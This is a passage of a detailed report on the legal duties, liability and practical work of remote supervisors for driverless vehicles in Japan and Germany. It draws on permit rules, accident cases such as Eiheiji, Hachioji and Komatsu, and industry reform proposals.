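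The commission can also suspend the permit for up to six months or revoke it if the company or its staff break the rules for driverless services, or if the operation plan no longer meets the permit criteria. For example, a company that no longer has enough responders to reach an accident quickly could lose its permit even without an accident. Before it issues an order or suspends or revokes a permit, the commission must hear the company and, for most commercial passenger and freight services, consult the authority that supervises the business.

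A revocation applies in only one prefecture, but the company cannot get a new permit anywhere in Japan for five years. The same bar applies to anyone who was a director of the company at the time of the events that led to the revocation, and to any other company that has such a person as a director. The public safety commissions report their decisions to the national commission so that a company cannot start again in another prefecture.

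These procedures take time, so the local police chief can impose a provisional suspension after an accident or an offence if there is an urgent danger. The suspension ends 30 days after the accident or offence, so it lasts 25 days if the police chief acts five days later. The company gets its chance to respond within five days after the decision instead of before it.

An accident alone is not a ground for revoking a permit. The Kagoshima police reason that a vehicle that meets the safety standards should not normally cause accidents, so if its behaviour seems to have caused one, there was probably also a breach of the law. In that case the police chief is to impose the provisional suspension. If the cause is unclear, the police advise the company to stop the service until it has found the cause and acted to prevent a repeat. The Eiheiji service stopped for several months after its collision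 in 2023. If another car runs into a driverless bus waiting at a red light, and nothing was wrong with the bus, the police may not suspend the permit.

The police can also demand documents, inspect the control room and question staff. They can ask the manufacturer about the vehicle's performance. By law, they cannot use the inspection power to gather evidence for a criminal case, so a criminal investigation has to proceed separately.

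### Japan: when there may be nobody to punish

The Road Traffic Act's rules for vehicles, including speed limits, still apply during specified automated operation, although its rules for drivers do not. If a programming error makes a bus exceed the speed limit, this breaks the law, and the police can act against the company's permit.

The criminal penalty for speeding, however, applies to a person whose act breaks the limit. The Kagoshima circular explains that the bus's movements result from the automated equipment, not from anything the permit holder or the supervisor did. If a programming error made the bus speed, there may be nobody to punish. But someone who deliberately altered the program so that the bus would speed, or who knew about a fault that was likely to cause speeding and did nothing about it, could be guilty.

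The same reasoning applies when somebody is hurt. A driver who negligently kills or injures someone commits a special offence punishable by up to seven years in prison. For a permitted Level 4 vehicle, prosecutors have to use the general offence of professional negligence causing death or injury, which carries up to five years. The circular lists the permit holder, the supervisor and the developer of the automated system as possible defendants. They could be guilty if they carelessly caused or overlooked a fault and this led to the accident. Courts would consider how the accident happened, what the system could do and what condition it was in.

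This leaves developers and supervisors with considerable uncertainty about how much testing is enough and how strangely a vehicle must behave before someone should have noticed a fault. Courts have long experience of judging whether a driver was careful at a junction, but they lack that experience with supervisors watching several screens.

### Japan's work on liability and accident investigation

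The Japanese government recognised that companies might hesitate to start services if they could not foresee their legal risks. In December 2023, according to City-Yuwa, it set up a working group on social rules for automated vehicles in the age of AI. The government used the group's conclusions in its *Mobility Roadmap 2024*, published in June 2024, and in the 2025 revision.

The transport ministry started its own working group in September 2024, mainly with driverless taxis in mind. The new group took up the questions from the first group that fell within the ministry's responsibility. Its interim summary of 30 May 2025 dealt with safety standards, compensation and the investigation of accidents to prevent similar ones.

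A criminal investigation looks for a person who committed an offence, and it can end without explaining why the software misjudged a cyclist. Engineers who fear prosecution also have good reason to say little. A separate safety investigation can concentrate on the cause, which other operators of the same vehicle need to know. The Kagoshima police's 2023 guidance left much of this work to the permit holder, which was supposed to report malfunctions to the commission and explain how it would prevent them in future. But a small bus company may not have access to the software it would need to examine.

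None of these reports changed anyone's liability by itself. City-Yuwa's late-2025 overview records policy work on both subjects but no new statute. The 2026 IATSS guidelines still attempt to derive the supervisor's position from the 2022 amendment.

### The case for a designated person

There may be nobody to punish in a case like the opening example, where a driverless minibus injured a cyclist without sending an alert. Under either law, that minibus has a supervisor. Does this close the responsibility gap?

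It helps to settle duties in advance, so that if a bus stops on a level crossing, the operator, the manufacturer and the maintenance firm do not have to discuss who will ring the railway. In Japan this is the supervisor's job, and the supervisor has trained for it before the shift begins. If nobody calls, a court can ask a simple question about a particular person's conduct. A legal duty also gives supervisors grounds to object if an employer wants them to do another task at the same time.

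The supervisor also gives other people someone to talk to. A passenger who feels ill or a police officer standing in front of the vehicle needs someone who can answer and arrange what is needed. This contact is useful even when the supervisor did nothing wrong.

Supervisors in both countries can stop the vehicle. The paper *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (Kriebitz, Max and Lütge, 2022) compares the German role to a remote control with a kill switch. If a delivery vehicle keeps circling the same block or is about to enter a flooded street, the supervisor can end the trip. This gives supervisors real control over problems that develop over minutes, so it is reasonable to blame a supervisor who knew about the danger and did nothing.

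### The case against: blame without control

Most collisions develop within seconds. If a supervisor reacts in 0.75 seconds, the figure the Japanese police used for a driver, and the link adds half a second of delay, a vehicle travelling at 30 km/h covers about ten metres before it begins to brake. This assumes that the supervisor was already looking at the right screen, which neither law requires, and that the stop command makes the vehicle brake immediately. In Germany, deactivation may instead make the vehicle continue to a safer place.

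In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the person nearest to an automated system's accident can end up with the blame, even if they had little control over what the system did. This protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish drew on earlier accidents, including the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France flight 447, in which operators had to deal with confusing automated systems and then received much of the public blame.

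The death of Elaine Herzberg fits this pattern only in part. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test vehicle killed Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had detected her more than five seconds earlier but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The blame was not arbitrary, because Vasquez was employed to watch the road and had been streaming a television programme instead. A German or Japanese supervisor has no duty to watch the road, so it would be much less fair to treat them the same way.

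People may expect more from supervisors than the law does. The Bundestag's research service says the German supervisor monitors the vehicle from outside, and calls the four duties "monitoring duties", although the act does not require constant monitoring. Kriebitz and colleagues' comparison with a remote control could also mislead readers, since the supervisor cannot steer. If lawyers and ethicists describe the role this way, a judge or journalist may well assume after an accident that the supervisor was supposed to be watching.

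The duty to be ready at all times adds to this risk. Kleemann and Arzt considered such readiness hard to define, and noted that legal scholars had already criticised the similar duty for Level 3 drivers. A supervisor busy helping the passengers of one bus is not ready when a second bus sends an alert. After an accident, it is easy to say that they should have turned to the second bus first.

The images stored in a Japanese control room can help the supervisor by proving that a danger was not visible on the screen, or harm the supervisor by showing, for example, that a cyclist was in the corner of the picture for two seconds. The cyclist is easier to spot in a replay because the viewer, unlike the supervisor at the time, already knows where to look.

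Kriebitz and colleagues criticised the German act for leaving open how a vehicle should behave when it cannot avoid harming someone. The act prohibits the system from weighing lives by personal characteristics, but does not specify whether it may, for example, treat a pedestrian who crosses illegally differently from one who obeys the rules. They argued that public institutions should decide this because companies lack the moral legitimacy to do so. Developers have to build the chosen rule into the software long before an accident. The supervisor does not take part in that choice and has no time to correct it when the accident happens.

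Philosophers have tried to define more exactly what kind of control makes somebody responsible. They call it "meaningful human control", a term from the debate about autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for it. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons, such as the reason to give a wobbling cyclist more room. Its behaviour must also be traceable to at least one designer or operator who understands what the system can do and accepts their own moral responsibility for what it does.

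This account does not require anyone to drive the vehicle remotely. A careful design team may have more meaningful control over how a minibus behaves around cyclists than a supervisor with a stop button. The account supports having human supervisors, but not tracing every decision back to them. An employer does not meet the second condition by appointing a supervisor without explaining the vehicle's weaknesses to them.

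### The supervisor's duties and the machine's decisions

Both sides are right about different parts of the job. Supervisors can fairly be held responsible for their own duties. A supervisor who approves a turn while an oncoming motorcycle is clearly visible, or leaves a stranded passenger's call unanswered for ten minutes, has made a decision or neglected a duty, and could have acted differently.

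In the cyclist's case, by contrast, the supervisor did not make or approve the minibus's prediction and had no reason to suspect that it was wrong. Holding the supervisor responsible for the collision would mean punishing them only because they had been designated as supervisor.

In a harder case between these two, the supervisor happens to be looking at the screen, sees the minibus drifting towards the cycle lane and has several seconds to stop it, but does nothing. No listed duty in either country clearly requires the supervisor to act. Most people would probably still blame them, and a court might find a general duty of care. The blame would be based on what this supervisor actually saw. It would be unfair to extend it to a colleague who was looking at another vehicle, because that would create the duty of constant watching that both countries chose not to impose.

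When the driving system makes the decision, both countries hold the company mainly responsible. The company or its insurer compensates the cyclist even if nobody is proved careless, and the company can lose the right to run the service. Engineers and managers may also be guilty of negligence if they ignored a known fault. If they did not, nobody is to blame, though the cyclist still receives money and perhaps an explanation.

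Some accidents with human drivers end like this too, for instance when a driver has a first, unforeseeable heart attack at the wheel. Such cases are rare, but a driverless fleet could produce many collisions in which no individual did anything wrong. It would then be tempting to blame someone in the control room. One way to reduce this risk is to let a company fill the German supervisor's role, as the industry has proposed. Another is to state expressly that a supervisor who has received no alert and has not noticed the danger is not at fault for failing to intervene.

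## Japan since 2023: supervisors in daily service

Eiheiji already had carts that one person ran from a control room at Level 3. In the spring of 2023 it became the first place in Japan to run them under the new permit system, with an operation supervisor instead of a remote driver.

### Eiheiji gives up its remote driver

The town needed three official decisions. The transport ministry's regional bureau approved the carts' automated system at Level 4 on 30 March. According to the ministry's announcement of 12 May 2023, its Fukui office registered the driverless passenger service on 2 May. The prefecture's public safety commission issued the permit on 11 May.

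According to METI's *Automated Driving Vehicle Approved as Automated Operation Level 4 System* (2023), the government wanted a service run by remote monitoring alone "around" fiscal 2022, which ended on 31 March 2023. The first decision, approval of the vehicle, came on 30 March. The service opened on 21 May, about seven weeks after the fiscal year ended, with two government ministers' offices represented. METI's *Automated Driving Mobility Services Configured with a Level 4 System Start* (2023) gave 28 May as the date for full service.

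The permit covers four seven-seat carts, one of them a spare. They follow a guide wire and radio tags along about two kilometres of the old railway line, from Aratani to a stop near the gate of the Eiheiji temple. METI's *Operation of Automated Driving Vehicle with a Level 4 System Approved* (2023) also lists the conditions that rule out automated operation, including heavy rain, snow, dense fog and darkness in which the carts could not detect pedestrians.

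The Level 4 section of the path is an easy road for the carts. It is about three metres wide, with passing places, and no other road crosses it. The remaining four kilometres have sixteen crossings, and there the town kept its carts at Level 2 with a safety attendant on board. These details come from 永平寺町's *自動運転「ZEN drive」の取組について* (2023), slides the town presented to a public transport workshop in Hyogo that November.

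### A shift at the monitoring post

The carts run on Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays from 10:00 to 15:10, with a break from December to February. Passengers pay 100 yen and do not book. A trip takes at least ten minutes at the top speed of 12 km/h. One person in the control room supervises up to three carts.

For most of a shift, the supervisor only has to check that the monitoring equipment is working. They have more to do when a cart stops on the path and will not restart by itself.

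A town-owned company runs the service and hires part-timers for the line, including older residents and local university students. Few students have the second-class licence that the remote operators used to need. The lighter requirements for supervisors suit the town's aim of building a service that local people could operate at a cost the area could afford.

### The collision with a parked bicycle

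On 29 October 2023, a cart carrying four passengers at about 4 km/h hit the pedal of a bicycle parked beside the path. The cart detected the contact and made an emergency stop, and nobody was hurt. The town found that the cart's sensor unit had recognised the bicycle but its camera had not (The Japan Times, 2023).

One of the two systems had detected the bicycle, but the cart still drove into it. Presumably the software did not brake on the sensor unit's reading alone. Such a design can make sense, because a cart that stops whenever either system detects something will also stop for many harmless objects, and each unnecessary stop may need the supervisor's attention.

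The newspaper's account of the findings covers the vehicle but not what the supervisor saw or did. The cart had not classed the bicycle as an obstacle, so it presumably sent no alert about it. At 4 km/h a cart covers a little over a metre per second, so a supervisor looking at the right picture might have had time to stop it. But they would have had to notice that a pedal was sticking out a few centimetres too far, which is hard to judge even from the front seat. The control room's recordings should have let investigators check whether the pedal was visible.

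Officials announced the suspension the next day, according to AFP's *Japan's first fully autonomous vehicle suspended*. The town planned to improve the carts' camera-based recognition and to resume service after the winter break. The announced remedy did not include closer monitoring from the control room. The carts were therefore out of service for at least four months, although three of those were the normal break and the accident itself caused the loss of about ten operating days in November.

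### How many permits

By early 2025 the police had issued seven permits for specified automated operation nationwide, according to a paper that the chair of the National Public Safety Commission submitted to a government meeting. *自動運転の“冷徹な現実”と“クロスセクター”の必然性【第44回】* (2026), a DIGITAL X article by Accenture consultants, puts the number of Level 4 services in business at nine in January 2026. Both figures are small, but they are not directly comparable, because the police counted permits, which may also cover trials, and a service that crosses a prefectural border needs more than one permit.

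In December 2022, the government set out a national strategy that aimed for driverless services in about 50 places by fiscal 2025 and more than 100 by fiscal 2027. With two months of fiscal 2025 left, Japan had nine services, less than a fifth of the first target.

Trials are much more common than permits. According to the Accenture consultants, the transport ministry's main support programme has reached 107 municipalities and other bodies. They complained that the vehicles and systems tend to disappear when the subsidy ends.

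Even the count of nine may be too high. In November 2026 an official in the ministry's road bureau wrote in DIGITAL X's *自動運転×道路に関する国土交通省の取り組み【第2回】* that some cities in the United States and China already had automated services, but that Japan had not reached the commercial stage, partly because of the public's strong concern for safety. The official probably meant services that are viable as businesses, which a weekend cart with a 100-yen fare is not.

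The permit procedure does not seem to be the main obstacle. Eiheiji's slides allow one or two months for testing the vehicle's performance, about a month for setting its operating conditions, at most 45 days for the police permit and a month for registering the passenger service. Even one after another, these steps take less than six months. But they come after months of trials on the route, and after the town has found the money and gained the support of its residents, council and existing transport companies.

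### Regular service with a driver still on board

Many Japanese buses described as automated have no operation supervisor, because a driver is sitting at the wheel. As in 2016, such trials need no police permit, according to the National Police Agency's slides of December 2025. City-Yuwa Partners add that this is true for any level of automation being tested.

The city of Tsukuba, the University of Tsukuba, Kanto Railway and two companies in the telecoms group KDDI started what they call full-scale operation of a bus line around the university on 2 October 2026. The line is an ordinary scheduled service. ケータイ Watch's *「自動運転バス」がつくばで本格運行、10月2日から* (2026) reported that its buses run at Level 2, with Level 4 planned for fiscal 2027. If a bus stops or sounds an alarm, the driver deals with it.

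Saga's bus is harder to classify. The city is running six round trips a day between the main station and a sports park until 22 December 2026, using a vehicle its transport bureau bought for the purpose. バスマガジン's *全区間レベル4相当で初の有償運行！ 佐賀の自動運転バスが社会実装へ前進!!* (2026) described this as the city's first paid trial at "Level 4 equivalent" over the whole route. The phrase refers to how much of the driving the system does and is not a legal category. A bus can drive itself the whole way while a driver remains responsible for it.

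Other projects, like Eiheiji, have chosen roads that suit the vehicle. Hitachi, north-east of Tokyo, and Tome, in Miyagi prefecture, have hosted trials of large buses on roads reserved for buses. A bus that stops there mainly delays other buses, and the company can warn their drivers itself. City-Yuwa report that Level 4 shuttles at the 2025 Expo in Osaka carried visitors on general roads among ordinary traffic. A stopped shuttle on such a road holds up everyone behind it, so moving it quickly matters much more.

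Large buses have usually had a member of staff on board to do this. The government has announced tests of driverless public buses for fiscal 2027, and The Straits Times' *Japan to test driverless buses for public transit from fiscal year 2027* (2026) reported that earlier tests used small vehicles or had a driver on board. Under the permit system, the person on board can be the operation supervisor. When the bus stops, an on-board supervisor can immediately look under it and, with the right licence, drive it away, whereas a remote one usually has to send somebody.

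A large bus without staff on board also needs another way to do the driver's small routine jobs. The same report lists opening the doors and changing the destination display among the functions that still needed new systems. Remote supervisors may take on some of these jobs, since the ministry invited developers of remote-monitoring systems to join the tests along with bus operators and manufacturers.

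City-Yuwa report that a commercial service with automated lorries began at Level 2 in July 2025 on the expressways between the Tokyo and Osaka regions, with the aim of reaching Level 4 in 2027.

### Crashes with a driver at the wheel

The more serious accidents have happened on services with a driver. On 29 August 2025 an automated bus on a trial in Hachioji, in western Tokyo, swerved left and hit a tree while travelling at about 20 km/h on a national road. The bus was carrying twelve passengers and three staff, and three people were slightly hurt. The city ended the trial two days early.

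According to the Tokyo metropolitan government's account, the crash had three technical causes. A design flaw made the system read an outdated target position, the system turned the wheel abruptly to steer back to it, and the collision-avoidance function did not operate. The investigators found that the flaw had existed since the system's development and reproduced the fault in a simulation.

The bus was running at Level 2, but the crash is relevant to Level 4 supervisors because vehicles of the same model had obtained Level 4 approval elsewhere. Those vehicles did not necessarily have the same flaw, since approval depends on the particular system and its operating conditions. At 20 km/h, a bus covers about 5.5 metres per second, and a roadside tree may be only a few metres away. The staff on board did not prevent the collision, and a supervisor in a control room would have had even less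 chance of doing so. The system was steering towards what it had identified as the correct path, so it may well have detected no fault to report until the bus hit the tree.

Komatsu's airport bus had a milder accident on 13 May 2026. It was turning into the station forecourt at Level 2, with no passengers, when its front left corner scraped the kerb. The driver stopped it by hand and the operator called the police. The city reported on 28 July 2026 that the wheels had not turned as far as the automated system had instructed, so the bus took the bend too wide. Engineers could not reproduce the fault in the depot or on the forecourt. They found nothing wrong with the automated driving software or the ordinary steering, and concluded that the fault was in the steering equipment used only during automated driving.

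The operator replaced that equipment and added two functions. One compares the steering angle the system requested with the actual angle, and stops the bus if they differ too much. The other corrects or stops a bus that is leaving its set line. Automated service resumed on 4 August, almost twelve weeks after the accident. The system previously had no such check of its own steering, so it could not have warned a remote supervisor. The system can now stop the bus before it reaches the kerb, and on a driverless service the supervisor would have to deal with each such stop.

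The transport ministry has collected other cases from trials it supported. It counted one accident or incident connected with the automated driving functions in 2022, two in 2023 and five in 2024, and attributed the increase to the larger number of trials. It counted another fourteen in 2024 that were unconnected with those functions. In its casebook for local trial organisers, the ministry warns that these are only the cases known to the department, not a national total. Calculating an accident rate would also require the distance driven.

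Some of the cases could easily happen to a supervisor as well as to a driver. In one, a vehicle came too close to a bus stop because its programmed route was wrong. The operator meant to press the emergency stop but pressed the ordinary stop button, so the vehicle slowed gently and hit the kerb. In another, a system error turned the steering the wrong way while a driver was working the pedals. The automatic safe stop did not work because the driver had partly taken over. The casebook also lists contributing factors compiled by ITARDA, Japan's traffic accident research institute, including a poor radio signal that disrupted the pictures sent to a remote operator.

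In another case, the automated vehicle correctly stopped for a pedestrian while turning left, and a scheduled bus hit it from behind. The bus driver was about to overtake and apparently did not expect the vehicle to stop there. This is one reason driverless vehicles carry a sign.

ITARDA also runs a committee that investigates accidents involving automated vehicles. The police and the transport ministry set it up in fiscal 2020, and in principle it deals with Level 3 and above, according to a January 2024 presentation by its chair, Yoshihiro Suda. That scope included the Eiheiji collision but in principle excluded the crashes in Hachioji and Komatsu, because a driver was responsible, although their causes were just as technical. In June 2026 the ministry announced that it would consider having the Japan Transport Safety Board, which already investigates air and rail accidents, investigate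 the causes of automated vehicle accidents.

### What the services cost

Eiheiji reported in an application for a government award that using one remote monitor for up to three carts had held down driver costs. This was before Level 4, so most of the staff savings came from the remote operator of 2021 rather than the supervisor of 2023.

Fare revenue is small. Between May and September 2023 the carts carried 1,011 people, or about 27 per operating day. If all of them had paid the full adult fare, the company would have taken about 2,700 yen a day, less than one part-timer's wages for the shift. Residents found the carts pleasant for an outing but too slow, and wanted door-to-door transport. The town concluded that automated vehicles could not yet replace residents' everyday transport.

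A bus in city traffic costs much more to set up. Fukui, the prefectural capital, budgeted 82 million yen for its project in fiscal 2026, according to the city's outline. One 16-seat bus was to make five trips a day around a 6.1 km loop for four weeks from 31 October, as preparation for Level 4 in fiscal 2027. That comes to nearly 590,000 yen per trip. Much of the budget presumably pays for preparation that a permanent service would not have to repeat every year, such as technical tests and work towards the permit. Still, the budget is more than twice the 37 million yen that Eiheiji spent on its conventional community buses in all of fiscal 2022.

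The Accenture consultants argued that removing the driver does not make a rural service profitable, because the operator still needs a monitoring system, a reliable communications network and people ready to go out whenever a vehicle gets stuck. A few responders can cover many vehicles in a city, but in the countryside distances are longer and fewer passengers share the cost. This is awkward for a policy meant to rescue rural buses, since the supervisor and the on-site responder cost least per passenger in the places that can most easily find drivers.

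The government is also supporting automation below Level 4. The ministry set up a headquarters for automated driving under its minister in January 2026, and the first of the seven measures it published in June was to promote "Level 2++" cars, in which AI does much of the driving but the driver remains responsible. The ministry wants to use them early in public transport, including local ride-sharing schemes. Each car still needs a driver, though the work might be easier for less experienced drivers.

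### Tokyo's robotaxis and cars without a driver's seat

Many more supervisors may soon work in Tokyo. The taxi app company GO, the American robotaxi company Waymo and the taxi operator Nihon Kotsu have agreed on a plan for about 100 fully driverless taxis there during 2027, according to 日本時事新聞's *運転席の無い自動運転車を想定、保安基準に新区分* (2026).

These taxis need the same permit as Eiheiji's carts. A taxi with only passengers on board needs a remote supervisor and an on-site responder who can get through Tokyo traffic to an accident anywhere in the service area. Three companies are involved, so someone must also decide which of them holds the permit and which employs the supervisors. The transport ministry's working group examined related questions in its 2025 interim summary, including outsourced management and the regulation of taxi-booking platforms.

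The vehicles may also change. On 19 November 2026 the ministry published draft safety standards for vehicles that people are not meant to drive. The draft defines them as vehicles that have an automated driving system and cannot exceed 6 km/h without it. It puts those that carry people in class 1 and the rest in class 2.

Many current standards were written for vehicles with someone in the driver's seat. For example, the steering gear must be unlikely to injure the driver in a crash, and the driver must be able to see the traffic behind in the mirrors. The draft adapts such rules for vehicles without a driver's seat, and exempts class 2 vehicles from rules that protect occupants, such as those on seats and seat belts. It also brings the UN regulation of June 2026 into Japanese law. Manufacturers applying for type approval would have to document how they will manage safety after their vehicles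 go into service, a task that the 2023 police guidance had left largely to permit holders.

The public can comment until 19 December. The ministry plans to bring most of the changes into force on 27 December and the rest, including parts of the rules for automated driving systems, on 30 January 2027.

The draft standards could change the operation supervisor's work in practice, though neither they nor the robotaxi plan alters the supervisor's legal duties or the need for a permit. A class 2 vehicle has no room for a supervisor, so its supervisor will always be remote. If a vehicle of either class stops in the wrong place and its automated system will not restart, nobody can get in and drive it back to the depot. At 6 km/h it could clear a level crossing in several seconds or reach the side of the road, but moving it any further would probably require a tow truck.

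## Germany since 2022: slow deployment and proposals to change the role

Germany's rules for driverless vehicles were complete in July 2022, nine months before Japan's took effect, but companies have made little use of them. In February 2026 the digital industry association Bitkom said the move from testing to regular operation had stalled while other countries were moving much faster. The best-known road projects are trials with staff on board. German technical supervisors have therefore had few chances to do the remote work that lawmakers intended for them in the 2021 act.

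### A parking garage and several road trials

The KBA granted the best-known early approval in November 2022, for a driverless parking system from Bosch and Mercedes-Benz in a garage at Stuttgart airport. The driver gets out near the entrance and starts the process with a phone app. Sensors in the building check the route while the car drives itself to a free space, and the car later comes back the same way.

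The Stuttgart garage is a poor test of technical supervision because in 2021 the government named automated parking as a function that could work without a supervisor. A car that stops in a garage also blocks an aisle rather than a road, and its owner is probably nearby.

Deutsche Bahn and the regional transport association RMV have been testing on-demand cars near Frankfurt in a project called KIRA. Volkswagen's subsidiary MOIA has been testing an automated version of the ID. Buzz van in Hamburg for its ride-sharing service. Both projects have used safety drivers.

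More companies turned to Germany in 2026. Momenta, a Chinese developer of driving software, obtained a nationwide test permit and chose Munich for a trial with Uber. Waymo also has plans for Munich. A nationwide permit is a limited advance, because test vehicles do not need an approved operating area. It gives a company more roads to test on, but staff must still ride along.

In June 2026, nearly four years after the ordinance came into force, the inspection organisation TÜV checked an autonomous vehicle in Berlin. Autohaus' *TÜV prüft autonom fahrendes Fahrzeug* described the check as the first of its kind and the vehicle as almost ready for the road.

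### Why road trials do not test remote supervision

Section 16 of the ordinance, which covers test permits, requires a technical supervisor who is "present on site" and reliable with regard to technical developments in motor traffic. It does not expressly require this person to be inside the vehicle. Bitkom reports that, in practice, authorities expect a responsible person to be physically present throughout. Test supervisors are also meant to be able to override the system, so the obvious place for them is at the controls.

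The rule makes sense for a system not yet approved, because someone on board can brake for a cyclist the vehicle fails to detect.

But the person in the vehicle makes most of the remote job unnecessary. They can look down the oncoming lane before the vehicle passes a parked van, so the trial does not show whether camera images would have been good enough for a manoeuvre release. Worried passengers will ask them instead of pressing an intercom button. A careful company would also put a second employee in a control room to practise, but this is still only a rehearsal, because if the control room is slow to respond, the person in the vehicle will probably deal with the problem first.

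The choice of passengers also makes trials less realistic. The ordinance does not explicitly provide for tests that anyone can join, and Bitkom reports that authorities usually treat the passengers as a closed group, chosen in advance. Having to register deters many people. Those who do register are probably more patient with the technology than the average passenger, so the company does not see the full range of difficult situations its supervisors will have to handle.

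Bitkom proposes allowing driverless tests in two stages. In the first, companies could run a vehicle without staff on board once the KBA had licensed it, even if the local authority had not yet approved the operating area. In the second, a test permit alone would be enough for driverless trips with a limited group of users. Bitkom also wants to open tests to unregistered passengers, with additional requirements for information, monitoring and official oversight.

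The proposal for licensed vehicles is easier to defend. By the time a vehicle is licensed, the KBA has examined its safety concept, and the remaining uncertainty is mostly about how the service works on particular roads, including the supervisor's role. Allowing driverless trips on a test permit alone would remove the person from the vehicle before the KBA had finished its work. Limiting those trips to a closed group of passengers would not reduce the risk to pedestrians, who have not agreed to take part.

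Either change would also require the Bundestag to amend the Road Traffic Act, because a ministry cannot override an act with an ordinance. Bitkom directs its testing proposals at the ordinance, but section 1i of the act requires the test supervisor to be on site, and section 1e allows regular driverless operation only in an approved area.

To get a test permit, a vehicle must already have an individual or type approval. Bitkom wants to abolish this requirement, which it says puts purpose-built driverless vehicles at a disadvantage. A converted van can meet the requirement more easily because its manufacturer can usually build on the approval of the ordinary model.

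### From a trial to a service

A company that wants to take its staff out of the vehicle needs approval for both the vehicle and its operating area. Bitkom complains that local authorities interpret the rules differently, which causes long waits and makes planning hard. It wants every authority to follow one national framework, based on an assessment guide published in 2024, and eventually wants the KBA to make these decisions. In the longer term, it would like a single approval to be valid throughout the EU.

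*Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes* (2026), by the KBA's president, Richard Damm, also called for simpler approval of vehicles and operating areas. At a Bundestag hearing on 23 February 2026, Damm suggested uniform national rules for the areas, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Verkehrsausschusses* (2026). Such rules would affect supervisors too, because the authority that approves the area also decides whether the keeper's staff and equipment are good enough. At present, a control room accepted in one state may have to be assessed separately in another.

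Bitkom also objects to duplicate checks, since a local authority can make the keeper pay for expert reports on abilities that the KBA has already examined. It would restrict the local check to the roads and other infrastructure. It would also delete the rule that compares the service's risks with those of local traffic, and replace the KBA's requirement that operation endanger nobody with "absence of unreasonable risk", the usual standard in the industry.

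Rewording the KBA's standard makes sense, but dropping the comparison with local traffic is harder to justify. A vehicle that is safe enough on a wide suburban road may be a poor choice for a narrow street outside a school, and the local authority is likely to know that street best. Bitkom answers that the authority already has to check whether the vehicle can handle the roads in question. That may be enough if the check is thorough, but whether a vehicle can cope with a street is a narrower question than how much danger the service would add there.

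Expanding an operating area is also awkward, because it is unclear whether adding a few adjoining streets requires a complete new examination. The approval also appears in each vehicle's registration certificate, so a larger area means new certificates for the whole fleet. Bitkom suggests requiring only a simple notification if the new streets are within what the KBA has licensed the vehicle to do, and recording the operating area in a separate document. Even under a simpler procedure, somebody would have to check mobile coverage on the new streets.

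Software updates could cause similar delays. Changes to a licensed vehicle need the KBA's permission before use, and Bitkom fears that this could apply to every update. If a software fault makes a vehicle repeatedly request a release at the same junction, its supervisors would have to keep responding until the KBA approved the fix. Bitkom wants updates graded by how much they affect the approval, which would let minor ones through quickly. Some corrections to driving behaviour would still deserve a proper check, because a vehicle that requests help less often is not necessarily safer.

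### How long the radio link may fail

Under the ordinance, the supervisor must be able to intervene "at any time" in the operating area. Read strictly, this rules out any interruption in the connection. Bitkom points out that short interruptions are normal, for instance when a vehicle switches mobile networks, and that even a robust system cannot prevent all of them. It argues that these interruptions do not make the vehicle unsafe, but that a strict authority might suspend or withdraw an approval because of them.

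Bitkom would count the requirement as met if the connection performs reliably overall and the vehicle has suitable backup and fallback systems. It wants the same clarification in section 1e of the act.

This would partly answer Kleemann and Arzt's 2021 question of how soon a vehicle must react to a lost connection. Few people would want a bus to make an emergency stop over half a second of lost signal, and such stops create risks of their own. At 50 km/h a bus travels about 28 metres in two seconds, a distance it should be able to cover safely without help.

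The proposal's weakness is its lack of a time limit. A vehicle with "suitable" fallback systems could stop three seconds after losing its connection, or three minutes after. In those three minutes, a passenger who needs help cannot reach anyone, and the vehicle may travel several streets from where the supervisor last saw it. Japan lets the company set the alert thresholds but has the police check them. Germany could similarly require keepers to state a maximum interruption in their application, which would also allow different limits for a 15 km/h shuttle and a bus on a main road.

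### A person or a company

Bitkom's most far-reaching proposal is to let a company be the technical supervisor. Individuals would still do the work, but on behalf of the company, which would divide it among them. Bitkom argues that requiring the supervisor to be a natural person makes large fleets inefficient and does not match how control rooms work. It cites Britain's "no user in charge" operator, an organisation that takes responsibility for vehicles with nobody on board to drive them.

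The ordinance treats supervision as one job with one set of qualifications, but in practice it includes quite different tasks. Industry standards such as the AVSC's distinguish remote staff who deal with the vehicle from those who deal with people. A single supervisor is now responsible for both, but a company could assign these tasks to different employees.

Bitkom also objects to the formal qualifications. It believes that a general academic degree does not prove somebody can work safely with a particular driving system, and that the requirement excludes capable people. It would prefer requirements for each task. It has the same complaint about the rules for maintenance managers, who need a master craftsman's certificate or an engineering degree. For them, Bitkom would accept relevant vocational training, for example as a mechatronics technician, together with a course from the manufacturer.

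This is close to the FDP's 2021 argument for letting bus drivers build on their skills. But an authority can check a degree quickly. If Germany drops the degree requirement, somebody has to define the tasks, design the training and test the candidates. Otherwise employers will set the standard themselves, and those short of staff will have a reason to set it low.

There are also good reasons to keep a natural person in the role. In 2021 the government worried that a company's internal arrangements could interfere with the supervisor's work, and dividing that work makes this more likely. Having a single supervisor also makes it clear who was responsible if nobody called the police.

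The personal checks would also have to change, since a company has no driving record. If only the company had to qualify, the authority might never see the record of the employee who decides whether a bus may cross a solid line. Bitkom does propose that keepers and supervisors no longer submit the register extracts, but only because authorities can get the information directly from the KBA. That change is sensible and does not depend on who holds the role.

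The Vienna Convention, as amended, is no longer much of an obstacle to appointing a company.

Both sides say they want to ensure that someone is responsible. Bitkom argues that the fleet operator should be the main party responsible for running the service, because it controls where vehicles operate, how staff monitor them, when they intervene and how the vehicles are maintained. The risk of a duty being neglected within an organisation is a separate problem. A company is better able to pay for harm and hire enough staff, but an individual can be expected to answer the phone.

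German law already makes a company responsible in most cases, since a bus operator will normally be the keeper. Bitkom's proposal would matter most when the keeper hires another firm to supervise its vehicles. Today the technical supervisor is an employee of that firm, not the firm itself, even though the firm decides how many people work each shift and how well they are trained. Making the firm responsible for those decisions would benefit its employees as well as accident victims.

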